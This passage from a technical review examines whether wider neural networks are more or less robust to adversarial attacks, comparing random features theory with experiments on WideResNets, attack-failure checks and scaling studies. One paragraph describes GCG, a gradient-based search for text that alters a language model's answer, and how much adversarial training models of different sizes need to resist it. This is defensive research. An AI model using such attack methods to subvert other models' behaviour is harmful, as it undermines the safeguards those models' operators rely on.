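Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to a larger local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope within reach of the attack. They proved that the gradient's length is at most of order √N for networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Their measurements are better evidence, because an upper bound can grow with width even if the gradient doesn't. In those measurements, wider networks generally had larger local Lipschitz constants throughout training.

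This is the opposite of what happens in very wide random features models, where adversarial training makes the model less sensitive but less accurate on ordinary inputs. Giving the attack more weight in training helps a wide WideResNet, whereas training without any attack worked far better in the noiseless random features example. The small drop in robust accuracy at factor 10 is therefore probably not caused by the kind of memorization seen in very wide random features models.

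*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* also varied only the width of an adversarially trained network. Robust error showed double descent, peaking at a widening factor of around 5 and falling beyond it. Doubling the factor from 10 to 20 lowered the final robust error. It also reduced the lowest robust error reached during training from 43.2 to 41.8 percent. Stopping the narrower network's training early lowered its robust error by 8.2 points, so the length of training mattered more than this change in width.

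The double descent peak also depends on the activation. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found it with ReLU but not with SiLU, a smoother alternative. A SiLU network with widening factor 4 performed as well as a ReLU network with factor 15, although SiLU's advantage disappeared at large widths.

### Failed attacks can make a network look robust

The reliability of measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find a damaging perturbation. If the loss is almost flat around an image, or the attack takes too few steps or steps that are too small, it can miss a perturbation that exists, making the network look more robust than it is. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a comparison between widths can be misleading if attacks fail more often at some widths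 than at others.

Chen, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, asked whether failed attacks could explain why earlier studies disagreed about the robustness of large networks. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on 3,000 MNIST images, and a ResNet on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. They trained each architecture at ten widths, from underparameterized to overparameterized, keeping the data and other settings fixed. None of the training was adversarial.

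They first attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within a budget. The largest Euclidean budgets were 3.0 for the convolutional network, 1.5 for the fully connected one and 0.3 for the ResNet. They then used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of them gradient-free, that needs no manual tuning. Finally, they checked for six indicators of failure in the gradient attacks, such as uninformative gradients, and found none.

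In all three architectures, the overparameterized networks had clearly lower error under attack than the smaller ones, and the trend was the same under AutoAttack as under the simpler attack. Error under attack kept falling at widths where accuracy on unperturbed images had stopped improving. With 1,000 test images, an error rate near 50 percent has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so small differences between neighboring widths could be noise, but the overall drop in error is much larger than that.

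Chen and colleagues also estimated Lipschitz constants. Their upper bounds were uninformative, but a lower estimate tracked the measured robustness of the fully connected network and the ResNet. The researchers describe overparameterization as necessary but not sufficient for smooth interpolation, in line with the law of robustness.

Hassani and Javanmard's finding concerns adversarial training, so these results don't contradict it. Under ordinary training, random features models become less sensitive and more accurate as they widen beyond N = n. The experiments show the same benefit when the network learns its features, and they show that failed attacks don't explain it.

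### Newer and larger models

Large models dominate recent results, but their training data and methods also differ. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the ranks of several WideResNets on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. On CIFAR-10, a network with 94 layers and widening factor 16 ranks first, two with 70 layers and factor 16 rank fifth and 43rd, and one with 28 layers and factor 10 ranks ninth. The ranking provides little evidence about the effect of width, because the first- and fifth-place networks have the same widening factor and two networks of identical size are 38 places apart.

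*VanillaBench* (2026) tested robust CIFAR-10 models against AutoAttack, which could change each color value by up to 8/255. The models' accuracy under attack ranged from 27 to 64 percent. On unperturbed images, they were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate than ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. Because each comparison holds architecture fixed, it isolates the effect of robust training on accuracy but does not measure the effect of width.

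Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 13.4-point drop in attack success rate, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data. However, model size and dataset size were correlated (0.59), and the models also differed in architecture and training method. Most were not adversarially trained, and the attacks were visible changes such as masks, corruptions and style shifts, with no limit on their size.

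The best model size also depends on the compute budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 to predict robustness from model size, dataset size and the quality of synthetic training images. It concluded that the previous best result had used a model too large for its compute budget, and it matched that result with 20 percent less training compute. A model can be too large for its compute budget without overfitting, because a larger network needs more compute for each training example.

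*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly measured how much adversarial training language models of different sizes needed before an attack succeeded at most 10 percent of the time. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to search for text that changes the model's answer. On a movie review task, the required compute grew with scale to the power of about 0.35 (estimated range 0.15 to 0.54), so a tenfold increase in scale would require only about 2.2 times as much defense compute. To keep compute similar across sizes, the researchers gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only 5, so the runs differed in number of rounds as well as size.

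### What a fair test would hold fixed

An experiment is evidence for or against the random features result only if it uses adversarial training and varies width while keeping the training examples, attack budget, penalty and depth fixed. Training also has to continue until the robust training loss stops falling, because early stopping can hide the harm. Choosing the best penalty separately for each width tests whether tuning can remove the harm, which is a different question.

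*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* comes closest to testing whether width harms robustness when the first layer is trained, since it varies only width and reports robust error at the end of training. Wu and colleagues' fixed-λ comparisons also hold the data and penalty constant, but they use a learning rate schedule chosen to limit overfitting. Vilucchio and colleagues ran a check with a trained ReLU network but did not vary its width.

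Even the closest match covers a limited range. The narrowest 34-layer WideResNet has nearly half a million weights for 50,000 images, so these experiments start well inside the overparameterized regime. An improvement between widening factors 10 and 20 does not rule out robust error rising at larger widths. The networks also do much better under attack than a constant guess, which has 90 percent robust error on CIFAR-10. The most relevant random features curves are therefore those for weak attacks, where robust error also falls with width before it rises.

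None of these experiments directly compares frozen and trained features. One could adversarially train the same two-layer network on the same examples at many widths, once with the first layer frozen and once with both layers trained. If robust error rose with width only when the first layer was frozen, then learning the features would remove the harm. If it rose in both cases, the random features result would extend to trained networks, at least on that data.
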